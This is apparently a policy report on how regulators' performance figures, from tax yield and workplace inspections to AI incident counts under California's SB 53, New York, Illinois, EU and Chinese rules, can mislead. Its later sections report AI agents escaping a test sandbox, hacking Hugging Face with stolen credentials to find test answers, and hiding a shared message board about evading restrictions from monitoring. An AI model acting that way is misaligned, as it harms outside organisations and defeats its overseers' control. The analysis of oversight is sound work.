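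The latest provisional estimate of the tax gap, for 2024–25, is 6.4%, or £59.2 billion, up from a revised 6.0% the year before. Yield in 2024–25 was £48.0 billion, about 5.2% of the tax owed. TaxWatch asks why the tax gap is growing if HMRC prevents so much more than it used to. One possible answer is that attempts to underpay have increased, so HMRC prevents more and still loses more. Another is that some of the reported prevention never happened. We would expect high yield and a growing gap in either case, so the two totals can't show which explanation is right.

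The same puzzle appears among the 2,000 or so largest businesses, which HMRC knows best because it assigns a manager to each one. The National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) found that yield from this group roughly doubled between 2021–22 and 2024–25, to £15.8 billion, while its tax gap rose from £3.9 billion in 2020–21 to £5.8 billion in 2023–24. HMRC had been using trends in yield as some assurance that it was keeping up with the risk, but the auditors said that yield alone cannot indicate the risk HMRC is not tackling. They still judged the work good value for money, and over the longer run the gap had shrunk from 1.7% to 0.7% of the tax due.

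HMRC sets its annual yield target to be consistent with official economic forecasts and an assumption that the tax gap stays stable, rather than to maximise yield. The OBR's *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies* reports HMRC's projection that the baseline yield it must deliver will rise by 42%, from £32.6 billion in 2023–24 to £46.3 billion in 2029–30, simply because there will be more taxpayers and each case will be worth more in cash. A record yield may therefore mean only that HMRC has kept pace with this growth. In 2025–26, HMRC's yield was its highest ever but narrowly missed the £50.4 billion target.

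A target like this suits a country where taxpayers keep making mistakes at about the same rate. If they became much more honest, HMRC would need less yield to hold the tax gap steady, and a target that assumed the old rate of mistakes would make HMRC appear to be failing.

### Arizona's serious violations

OSHA relies on comparison between states, and its measures include no estimate of what inspectors miss. Its *FY 2024 Follow-up Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation (FAME) Report* examines Arizona's inspectorate over the year to September 2024. One measure is the average number of serious, wilful, repeated and unclassified violations per inspection. The three-year national average was 1.74, and OSHA accepts anything within 20% of it, from 1.39 to 2.08. A result outside these limits, which OSHA calls the "further review level", triggers a closer look at the inspectorate's work.

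Arizona's result was 1.15, below the band but up from 0.87 the year before. OSHA said inspectors had become better at identifying serious hazards as they gained experience and training. In the findings equation, this attributes the rise to the detection rate rather than to more dangerous workplaces.

This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The same OSHA report describes staff turnover and a shortage of trained inspectors. A year later, the Industrial Commission of Arizona's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the inspectorate still had too few inspectors who could work alone, because so many were in training, and that it struggled to keep experienced people, whom private companies could pay more.

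For less serious violations, Arizona's inspectors averaged 1.66 per inspection, far above the band of 0.75 to 1.12. Counting serious violations too, they found 2.81 per inspection, slightly more than the national figure of 2.68. But they classed only 41% of these as serious, compared with 65% nationally. Arizona's share the year before was only 27%.

Growing experience could explain the increase if inspectors had learned to recognise as serious some hazards they used to record as minor. But the inspectorate may also have visited different workplaces, since it spent part of the year working through more than 1,000 complaints it had earlier failed to process. Or Arizona's mix of industries may produce more minor violations. Arizona told OSHA that it had classified the minor violations correctly, and OSHA planned to read a selection of case files the following year. Reading files can show whether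 inspectors misjudged the hazards they recorded, but finding hazards they missed would take a second visit, like the federal re-inspections of nursing homes.

OSHA's average number of violations per inspection can also rise when workplaces with few violations fix them, because OSHA divides only by inspections that found at least one violation. Suppose inspectors visit ten workplaces, of which five have one serious violation each and five have three. That is 20 violations, or 2 per inspection. If the five better workplaces then fix theirs, 15 violations remain, but the clean workplaces drop out of the calculation and the average rises to 3. Dividing by all ten inspections would give 1.5.

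### Is a low "percent in compliance" good?

OSHA also measures the percentage of inspections in which inspectors cite nothing, which it calls "percent in compliance". In Arizona's health inspections, which deal with hazards such as chemicals and noise, the figure was 27.86%, well below the band of 35.34% to 53.01%. OSHA viewed this low figure favorably, although the measure's name suggests that higher is better for workplaces. Arizona had issued citations in a larger share of its inspections, so OSHA said it "performed better than the national average" at identifying violations.

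OSHA's reading makes some sense because it was grading the inspectors, and an inspector who finds nothing may not have looked hard. OSHA has also long read the figures this way. Its review of Arizona's work in 2015 (OSHA, 2019) described a falling percentage in compliance and a rising number of serious violations per inspection as signs that the state was on the right track towards the national averages.

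But the figure could also be low because Arizona's workplaces are more hazardous than those elsewhere, or because its inspectors target the riskier ones, as is likely when visits are scarce. Arizona carried out 616 inspections in 2024 against a goal of 1,175, and reached 0.47% of its workplaces, about half the national rate.

OSHA's bands have upper and lower limits, but it doesn't treat the two alike. It said that Arizona's average penalty for a serious violation, $5,476 against an upper limit of $4,742, was "not a cause for concern", but it did follow up on the high number of minor violations. In practice, OSHA's officials ask about a result outside the band, then decide whether it is a concern based on what they already believe about good inspection.

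Sometimes the number is wrong. Arizona appeared to have kept 97.41% of the penalties it proposed, well above the band. Its managers told OSHA that this figure was probably inaccurate because two computer systems did not exchange data properly. Under a target with only a minimum, it would have counted as an excellent result.

### When the whole country moves

OSHA calculates the band from a national average, so the band moves when the average does. For minor violations, it rose from 0.71–1.07 in 2023 to 0.75–1.12 in 2024. A moving band has an advantage over a fixed target when the number being measured shrinks with success. If workplaces across the country became safer, inspectors everywhere would find less, the band would drop, and no state would face questions just because its findings had fallen along with the average.

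However, the band would also drop if inspectors everywhere became less thorough. Arizona's 1.15 would fall inside the band, with no change in Arizona, if the national average slipped 18%, from 1.74 to about 1.43. Such a fall could come from weaker enforcement rather than safer workplaces. Stone Update's *Slower Pace Seen in OSHA Inspections*, a trade-press article, reported a slowdown in federal inspections and 42% fewer wilful violations while the government was closing OSHA offices. To the extent that federal results enter the national average, weaker federal enforcement makes weak state enforcement look normal. Comparing states can therefore identify Arizona as unusual without showing whether the country as a whole is doing well.

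OSHA has changed how it monitors state plans more than once. According to OSHA, it developed its state monitoring system, with further review levels, in 1981 and 1982. A later OSHA manual abolished the review levels and held quarterly discussions of each state's goals instead of comparing states with federal activity. OSHA revised its measures again in 2012, according to ISHN's *OSHA updates state plan evaluation system* (2012), and the 2024 review again uses review levels.

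### What an AI regulator could borrow

An AI regulator can easily adopt some of these practices. If it wants credit for prevention, it can do as HMRC does and publish what it recovered or corrected separately from what it estimates it prevented, so readers can see which part is growing. It can also follow OSHA by checking the records behind an unusual number before deciding whether the news is good or bad.

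The arithmetic is harder to apply to AI regulation, because tax and workplace-safety regulators have thousands of cases and decades of data. Arizona's 1.15 represents roughly 500 serious violations from more than 400 inspections, so a result that far below 1.74 is unlikely to be due to chance. The Chatbot Safety Office had ten findings in its second year. A band of 20% either side of ten runs from 8 to 12, and the count would fall outside it by chance in about four years out of ten. The Office would need around 100 findings a year to reduce that to about 4% of years. A regulator of the handful of frontier developers will never have that many findings, and it has no set of similar inspectorates from which to calculate an average.

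Estimating prevention is harder still. HMRC could put a value on its prompts because it had already measured how much a common, repeated mistake was costing it, which was £20 million a year. An AI regulator could eventually do the same for routine faults in chatbots, by comparing how often companies skip a test before and after it issues guidance. It has no such baseline for a rare and severe accident that has not yet happened. HMRC can also add up very different cases in pounds, whereas a missing test report and a dangerous model have no common unit. If an AI regulator claimed to have prevented a given amount of harm, its estimate would depend on assumptions at least as much as HMRC's litigation figure does, and it would have no equivalent of the tax gap to compare the estimate with.

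## How are performance standards for AI oversight written and reported?

Outsiders can question HMRC's yield and OSHA's violation averages because both agencies publish how they calculate these figures. If an agency publishes only the number, outsiders can't check it or tell when the agency has redefined it.

A written specification makes that harder. The *Corporate Plan 2026–30* (2026) of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources is a useful model because it sets out 14 performance measures in the same format. The department hosts the country's new AI Safety Institute and also regulates rocket launches and the accuracy of shop scales.

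### What a complete specification contains

Each of the 14 measures has a definition, a type, a target, a data source, a calculation method and a note of any change from the previous year. The type is output, efficiency or effectiveness, and "effectiveness" covers both compliance and outcomes. The department also explains why each measure matters. Two of its measures look like this:

| Part | Space safety | Trader audits |
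|---|---|---|
| Definition | Keeping space activities safe through regulation | Increasing compliance with measurement rules |
| Type | Effectiveness | Effectiveness |
| Target | No deaths, serious injuries or damage to other property from authorised activities | Improve the compliance rate by at least 10% |
| Data source | Department records, accident investigations, and reports from the launch safety officer or launch company | Internal databases |
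| Method | Count the casualties and cases of damage | Compare the final compliance rate with the rate at the first audit, for the same traders |
| Change from last year | None | New method, so results are not comparable with earlier years |

Without the last row, a reader could mistake a change of method for a change in traders' behaviour. Readers also need the data source to know who supplies the figures and whether they have a reason to skew them.

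### Zero casualties

The space target is appealing because no agency would want to announce that it aims for one death. Fewer casualties are also better at any level of industry compliance, so a drop in the number can never become a bad sign.

This target is weak because a result of zero provides very little information when launches are rare. If one launch in ten ended in a serious accident, which would be an appalling record, a year with five launches would still pass without one about 59% of the time. A year with no launches would always meet the target. The count would also stay at zero if a rocket fell into the sea just short of a fishing boat.

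The target covers only authorised activities, so an accident at an unlicensed launch would not count either. The launch company may supply the report itself. This is probably tolerable for deaths, which are hard to hide, but it would be a bigger problem if the department wanted to count near misses.

### Trader audits

The National Measurement Institute, part of the department, audits traders to check that customers get the quantity they pay for. Until this year, it compared the share of traders breaking the rules at initial audits with the share breaking them at follow-up audits. It now compares the initial and final compliance rates of the same traders.

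In a hypothetical case, inspectors audit 100 traders and 70 comply. When the inspectors return to the 30 that failed, 18 have fixed the problem. Under the old method, non-compliance appears to rise from 30% to 40% (12 of 30), because the follow-up audits cover only traders that had already failed. Under the new method, compliance rises from 70% to 88% (88 of 100), which matches what happened.

The new method has a different flaw when most traders comply from the start. If 92 of the 100 pass the first audit and the other eight all correct their mistakes, compliance rises from 92% to 100%, an improvement of only 8.7%. The Institute then misses its target even though every trader now complies. A 10% improvement is impossible if the initial rate is above about 91%. The plan does not make clear whether the department means ten percentage points instead, in which case the limit is 90%.

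So the measure rises when inspectors get better at correcting traders, but falls when more traders already comply at the first audit. The Institute would score best in a trade where many businesses fail the first audit and nearly all pass the second. The target makes more sense if inspectors choose traders who are likely to fail, since the initial compliance rate would then stay low. The simplest remedy is to publish the initial and final rates next to the improvement, which the Institute already calculates from them.

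### Targets without a direction

Another measure in the plan concerns an Australian law that makes developers of major projects give local suppliers a fair chance to bid. The department used to aim to "maintain or increase" the percentage of new suppliers that these projects hired. It now aims only to "measure" that percentage, because the result depends heavily on factors outside the department's control. The department will keep publishing the figure for transparency, but it no longer affects whether the department meets its target.

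The department kept a target direction for a related measure, although one may not be appropriate. It wants to maintain or increase the percentage of project reports that achieve the law's obligations "via regulatory intervention". The plan's wording could mean the share of all reports that needed the regulator's help and then complied, which will fall as more developers get their reports right the first time. It could also mean the share of faulty reports that the regulator managed to fix, which need not fall.

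Some targets follow recent results. For the share of grant work completed on time, the department replaced "year-on-year maintenance, or increase" with a fixed minimum of 90%, after reaching 90.8% in one quarter. A fixed minimum has an advantage when the share is already high, because ordinary bad luck could make the department miss a target that allows no decline. But a minimum this close to the current result mainly guards against a large decline.

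### The institute with no measure

None of the 14 measures covers the AI Safety Institute. The department says the Institute's job is to help the government understand and manage risks from frontier AI, support other regulators, and shape how companies develop and deploy the technology. The department also says that some of its priorities, which it doesn't name, are "too early in their development for meaningful performance measurement". The new Institute is an obvious candidate.

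There is a good case for waiting, because an institute that committed itself to 20 model tests a year might keep running 20 after its staff had learned that five deeper ones were more useful. But an institute that waits cannot go back later and collect the kind of baseline that HMRC had for its online prompts. The supplier measure suggests a compromise, which is to define a number and publish it without a target until the department understands what makes it change.

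### What California will count

American state laws on frontier AI require information about incidents, but they don't define what a good result would be.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

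The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if someone dies or is hurt as a result
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
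- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. We therefore expect very few reportable incidents in most years, so the count has the same weakness as Australia's space target. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that even the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold.

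The public cannot request the individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information, beginning on 1 January 2027. The act doesn't explicitly require this report to be published. It will probably become public, though, because the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its online list of reports owed by agencies, has a space for a link to each year's edition. The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on warnings from developers' employees, starting on the same date.

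The annual report covers incidents that the Office has reviewed since the previous report. The Office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. If the Office reviewed more public reports one year, the annual report could include more incidents even if incidents happened no more often.

Two other provisions could change the total:

- The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A change would alter which companies have to report.
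- The Office may designate a federal rule as an acceptable substitute for California's reporting duty, even if the federal rule does not require reports to California. If several developers took that route, California's count could fall with no improvement in safety.

The second possibility is plausible. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, proposed in June 2026, that would make the states' approach federal law.

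A specification like Australia's would include a yearly note of such changes. SB 53 requires no such note and sets no target for the number of incidents. It also doesn't require a count of penalties, although the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

The law's purpose helps explain the missing target. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks that policymakers can use later. A year with many detailed incident reports would then mean the law was succeeding at gathering evidence, even though the reports would be bad news about the safety of the models.

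### New York and Illinois

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois. All three concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, though their incident counts may still differ. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

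| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Agency in charge of incident reports or the law as a whole | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for the most urgent incidents | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
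| Distinctive feature | Annual summary of incidents | Registration of large developers | Compulsory outside audits |

The New York details come from National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and KPMG identifies the Illinois agency. The Illinois deadlines come from Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, which was published before the governor signed the bill. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that he signed it on 6 July 2026 and that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

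New York's shorter deadline could lead it to record more incidents than California from the same events. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour deadline depends on a "reasonable belief" standard. A developer in California has two weeks to find out what happened, whereas one in New York may have to report while it is still unsure, and some of those early reports will probably turn out to be false alarms.

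The laws also cover different models. New York's applies only to models that companies develop or operate at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit. Since most frontier models are available everywhere, a single incident could still appear in all three states' records, and adding up the totals would count it three times.

New York also exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said that the new oversight office would issue annual reports. What those annual reports include will matter a great deal, because outsiders will have little other information. A report that gave only the number of incidents would be much less useful than one that also gave the number of registered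 developers and how many incident reports were false alarms.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers, such as documenting how they trained a model. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, took effect the same day, although systems already on sale got a few extra months to start marking AI-generated content.

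The rules for "high-risk" systems were also supposed to start then, but EU lawmakers postponed them. Systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, so those reports will probably start late. A low number of reported incidents in 2026 or 2027 will partly reflect this delay.

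Member states must report to the Commission every year on the fines they issued under the Act and any related court cases. Their market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, must also report each year on prohibited AI practices and what they did about them. Every two years, member states report on the money and staff available to their authorities. These reports cover inputs, findings and penalties, but the Act doesn't define what number of fines would be good.

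The wording refers to prohibited practices "that occurred", but an authority can report only those it knows about, so the figure will be a count of findings. An authority with three staff and no complaints procedure could report no prohibited practices even if some had occurred.

The total value of fines would be even harder to interpret. For a large company, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so one fine against a technology giant could exceed the total of hundreds against small firms. National totals also exclude fines on providers of general-purpose models, because the Commission issues those. So a country could report no fines in a year when the Commission penalised the largest developer based there.

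The reports allow some comparison between countries. If fines fall, better compliance is a more plausible explanation in a country that has doubled its authority's staff than in one that has halved it. The Commission would also need the number of investigations to make that comparison properly.

### China's pass marks

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains the numeric targets that the American and European laws lack. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the registration of services that can influence public opinion. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these pass marks:

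| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Training data free of illegal or "unhealthy" content, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% |
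| Training data free of such content, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% |

The main text requires the 90% mark for answers. The refusal thresholds come from an appendix that describes assessment methods "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are.

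The two refusal thresholds work well together. A model that refused every question would score 100% on the questions it should refuse, but it would exceed the 5% limit on refusing questions it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid sensitive topics altogether.

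The standard sets a higher mark for clean training data when software checks it than when people do, but doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that software misses more bad items. If 4% of the data is bad, a careful human reader will find it 96% clean, while software that detects only half of the bad items will find it 98% clean. The higher mark would then be no stricter than the lower one, and anyone comparing the two would need to know the detection rates.

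A pass mark makes clear which direction is better, but once every service passes, the pass rate can't show further improvement. Chance also affects who passes. A model that would refuse 93% of all such questions should fail, but with a sample of 300 it has about a one-in-ten chance of passing.

Scores from different years may not be comparable either, because testers must update the question banks at least once a month. If the new questions are harder, a model's score can fall even though the model hasn't changed. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If they train and test on the same questions, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned the answers.

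The meaning of a high score also depends on which risks the standard covers. It lists 31, including discrimination, harm to people's health, and incitement to "overthrow the socialist system". A model's score could therefore rise because the model is safer or because it complies more closely with Chinese censorship.

### What testing institutes count

Government testing institutes mostly report how much testing they have done. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, said in 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 models.

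Running totals of outputs, such as CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations, cannot fall even if the work stops. A yearly count would be more informative because it would fall if CAISI completed fewer evaluations.

The American and British totals are also in different units, and neither comes with a target. An institute that tests one model for its ability to help with hacking and then for its knowledge of biological weapons could record that as one model or two evaluations. An evaluation could be an afternoon of automated questions or months of work by specialists.

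Better compliance wouldn't consistently raise or lower these numbers, because the institutes do not enforce rules. The number of evaluations depends on how many models companies release, whether they grant access, and how many staff the institute has. If developers shared models before release more willingly, the count would probably rise. That would be a good sign of cooperation, but not evidence that the models were getting safer.

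### Which way should each number move?

The table below assumes that companies comply better while the regulator's effort stays the same. The last column gives any direction that the law, standard or plan itself states.

| Measure | Expected movement if compliance improves | Direction stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: casualties from authorised space activities | Falls, or stays at zero | Yes, zero |
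| Australia: improvement between first and final trader audits | Shrinks if more traders pass the first audit | Yes, but the opposite: at least a 10% improvement |
| California: critical safety incidents reviewed | Falls if incidents become rarer, rises if developers report more of them | No |
| California: warnings from developers' employees | Falls if there is less to report, rises if employees feel safer speaking up | No |
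| New York and Illinois: critical safety incidents reported | As in California | No target in the template they follow |
| EU: fines issued by member states | Falls | No |
| EU: prohibited practices reported | Falls | No target, though the practices are illegal |
| EU: money and staff of national authorities | No clear movement | No |
| China: answers free of the listed risks | Rises, if the questions stay equally hard | Yes, at least 90% |
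| China: refusals of questions the model should refuse | Rises, on the same condition | Yes, at least 95% |
| China: refusals of questions the model should answer | Falls, on the same condition | Yes, at most 5% |
| China: training data free of illegal content | Rises, if the checks stay equally thorough | Yes, at least 96% or 98% |
| CAISI and the UK institute: evaluations completed or models tested | No clear movement | No |

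The assumption that enforcement effort stays constant is unrealistic for most of these programmes. National authorities in the EU are only beginning to issue fines, so the totals will probably rise for a few years even if companies comply better each year. The National Law Review reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The unit will presumably find violations that nobody was looking for before.

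Better compliance can also push the count in the California row up and down at once, because reporting an incident is itself a legal duty. Suppose developers have ten reportable incidents one year and report four, then have six the next year and report all of them. Incidents have fallen by 40%, but the official count has risen from four to six.

None of the specifications includes a line for this kind of problem. The Australian format comes closest, since it records the method and any changes to it, but its target for trader audits shows that a well-documented measure can still be assigned the wrong direction. Sparrow's warning about choosing a direction in advance also applies, so a useful extra line would state when the figure is expected to rise or fall. For California's annual report, it might read: "This figure is expected to rise while developers are learning to report, then fall if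 incidents become rarer. It is not comparable across years in which the definition of a frontier developer changes."

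## What does it mean when an AI regulator receives few incident reports?

California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and the number in it will probably be very low. That could mean that little went wrong. It could also mean that developers didn't notice incidents, that they noticed them and kept quiet, or that they reported everything required under a definition that covers almost nothing. As with findings, these possibilities fit into a product:

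R = I × s × n × r

Here R is the number of reports, I the number of incidents, s the share of incidents that meet the legal definition, n the chance that someone at the company notices an incident, and r the reporting rate among incidents the company has noticed.

In the Chatbot Safety Office's first year, companies reported 12 of the 30 incidents that the law required them to report. Suppose that 60 incidents happened in all and half met the definition. If companies noticed 80% of those and reported half of what they noticed, the equation gives 60 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 12. The second year could go several ways:

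| | I | s | n | r | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 12 |
| Fewer incidents, and companies notice and report more | 40 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 18 |
| Fewer incidents, nothing else changes | 30 | 50% | 80% | 50% | 6 |
| Companies keep more incidents to themselves | 60 | 50% | 80% | 25% | 6 |
| Companies monitor their chatbots less | 60 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 6 |
| Lawmakers narrow the definition | 60 | 25% | 80% | 50% | 6 |

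In the second row, incidents fall by a third, but reports rise by half because companies now obey the duty to report. A newspaper that reported a 50% rise in AI incidents would be wrong about the direction of the change.

This effect wears off because companies already reported 40% of reportable incidents in the first year, so perfect noticing and reporting could multiply the count by at most 2.5. After that, the count can only rise or fall with the number of incidents. If incidents halve in the third year, from 40 to 20, and companies report the same share of them, reports fall from 18 to 9. This is another inversion, because the earlier rise to 18 and the fall to 9 are both good news.

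An inspectorate at least knows how many inspections it made. With incident reports, lawmakers set s, but n and r depend mostly on the companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they reasoned Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke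 in using stolen credentials, among other methods.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had also been slow to notice what came before the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a conference talk by two OpenAI employees. Several copies of the model had been using an internal software library as a message board to share ways of getting around restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for about two months, until staff looked into an outage caused by unusually heavy traffic. They reset the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. If OpenAI's own monitoring can miss this for two months, n may be well below 100% even at the best-equipped companies.

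Anthropic's response shows how much the count depends on whether anyone looks for incidents. The attack apparently prompted the company to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and it found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Those intrusions had already happened, so the review raised the count (n) without changing the number of actual incidents (I).

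KQED warned in July that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not prove they had no such incidents, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

### The words that kept it out of California's count

According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The site does not quote him naming the clause that decided this, but the statute's wording explains most of the result.

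The breach comes close to several of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Theft of or tampering with model weights** counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody was hurt.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** covers the right kind of conduct. The text reproduced by AGORA lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. But known losses at Hugging Face were nowhere near the law's $1 billion threshold.
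- **Loss of control** describes the event well. The category fails on the words "causing death or bodily injury", and without them the breach would probably have been reportable.
- **Deceiving the developer** requires no injury, so this is the only category open to real argument.

Arnold and Llerena examine whether the deception category applies. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may simply have used every available means without hiding it. The law excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion arguably does not apply because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running.

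The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which Arnold and Llerena consider far short of the mass casualties or damage the law is meant to address. They also point out that the requirement is circular, because officials may need a detailed report to judge whether an incident shows increased risk, but the developer has to report the incident only if it does.

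The Office defended the definition, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A state agency with few AI specialists might reasonably prefer a handful of serious cases to hundreds of minor ones. But this is a better reason to exclude trivial hacks than to exclude an autonomous attack on another company.

A total of zero in California's first summary would mean only that the Office reviewed no incident that met the definition. Developers could still have lost control of their models. Because s is zero for incidents like this one, the count would stay at zero whether there was one such attack in the year or fifty. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the breakouts Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either. New York and Illinois define critical safety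 incidents in the same words, so their totals will leave out the same kinds of incidents.

Even if the state received no incident reports, there would be some doubt about compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state may also know more about risks than the number of reports indicates, because large developers must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and are not included in the incident count.

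### Why Brussels heard about it

OpenAI did notify the European Commission, a spokesman confirmed on 23 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The EU's wording is broader. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as well as death and injury. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most powerful models, goes further. It gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach", expressly including cyberattacks, even if nobody is hurt.

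Lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself required the notification. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models was unreleased. Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test (MLex, 2026). A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx, which cites Euronews.

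If Küsters is right, the EU heard about the breach partly because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Another developer in the same position could lawfully say nothing, so a count of EU reports would partly measure how cooperative companies are.

The same summer produced other incidents, which reached the AI Office by different routes:

| Incident | Who made it public | What the EU authorities received |
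|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | A notification |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic | A briefing before the announcement |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers | An incident report, date undisclosed |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | Outside researchers | No formal report |

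The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes the briefing. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to the wiki by 3,103 agents, which had used it between May and July to store results and leave one another hints, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The code has no obvious deadline for such a case, in which a model misbehaves without measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

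In the wiki case, a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported eleven days later that it had not. The spokesman's direct statement is probably the better evidence. In the RubyGems case, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly.

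These events count as two formal reports, four cases or six incidents, depending on the counting rules. The code also lets a company cover several similar incidents in one report, so an authority that published only "reports received" could record a fall because companies had started to combine incidents.

### Counts published so far

There is little official data to compare with these cases. The earliest summary that the State of California lists is due in January 2027. The Commission's spokesmen have confirmed individual reports, but those confirmations don't show how many it has received in total.

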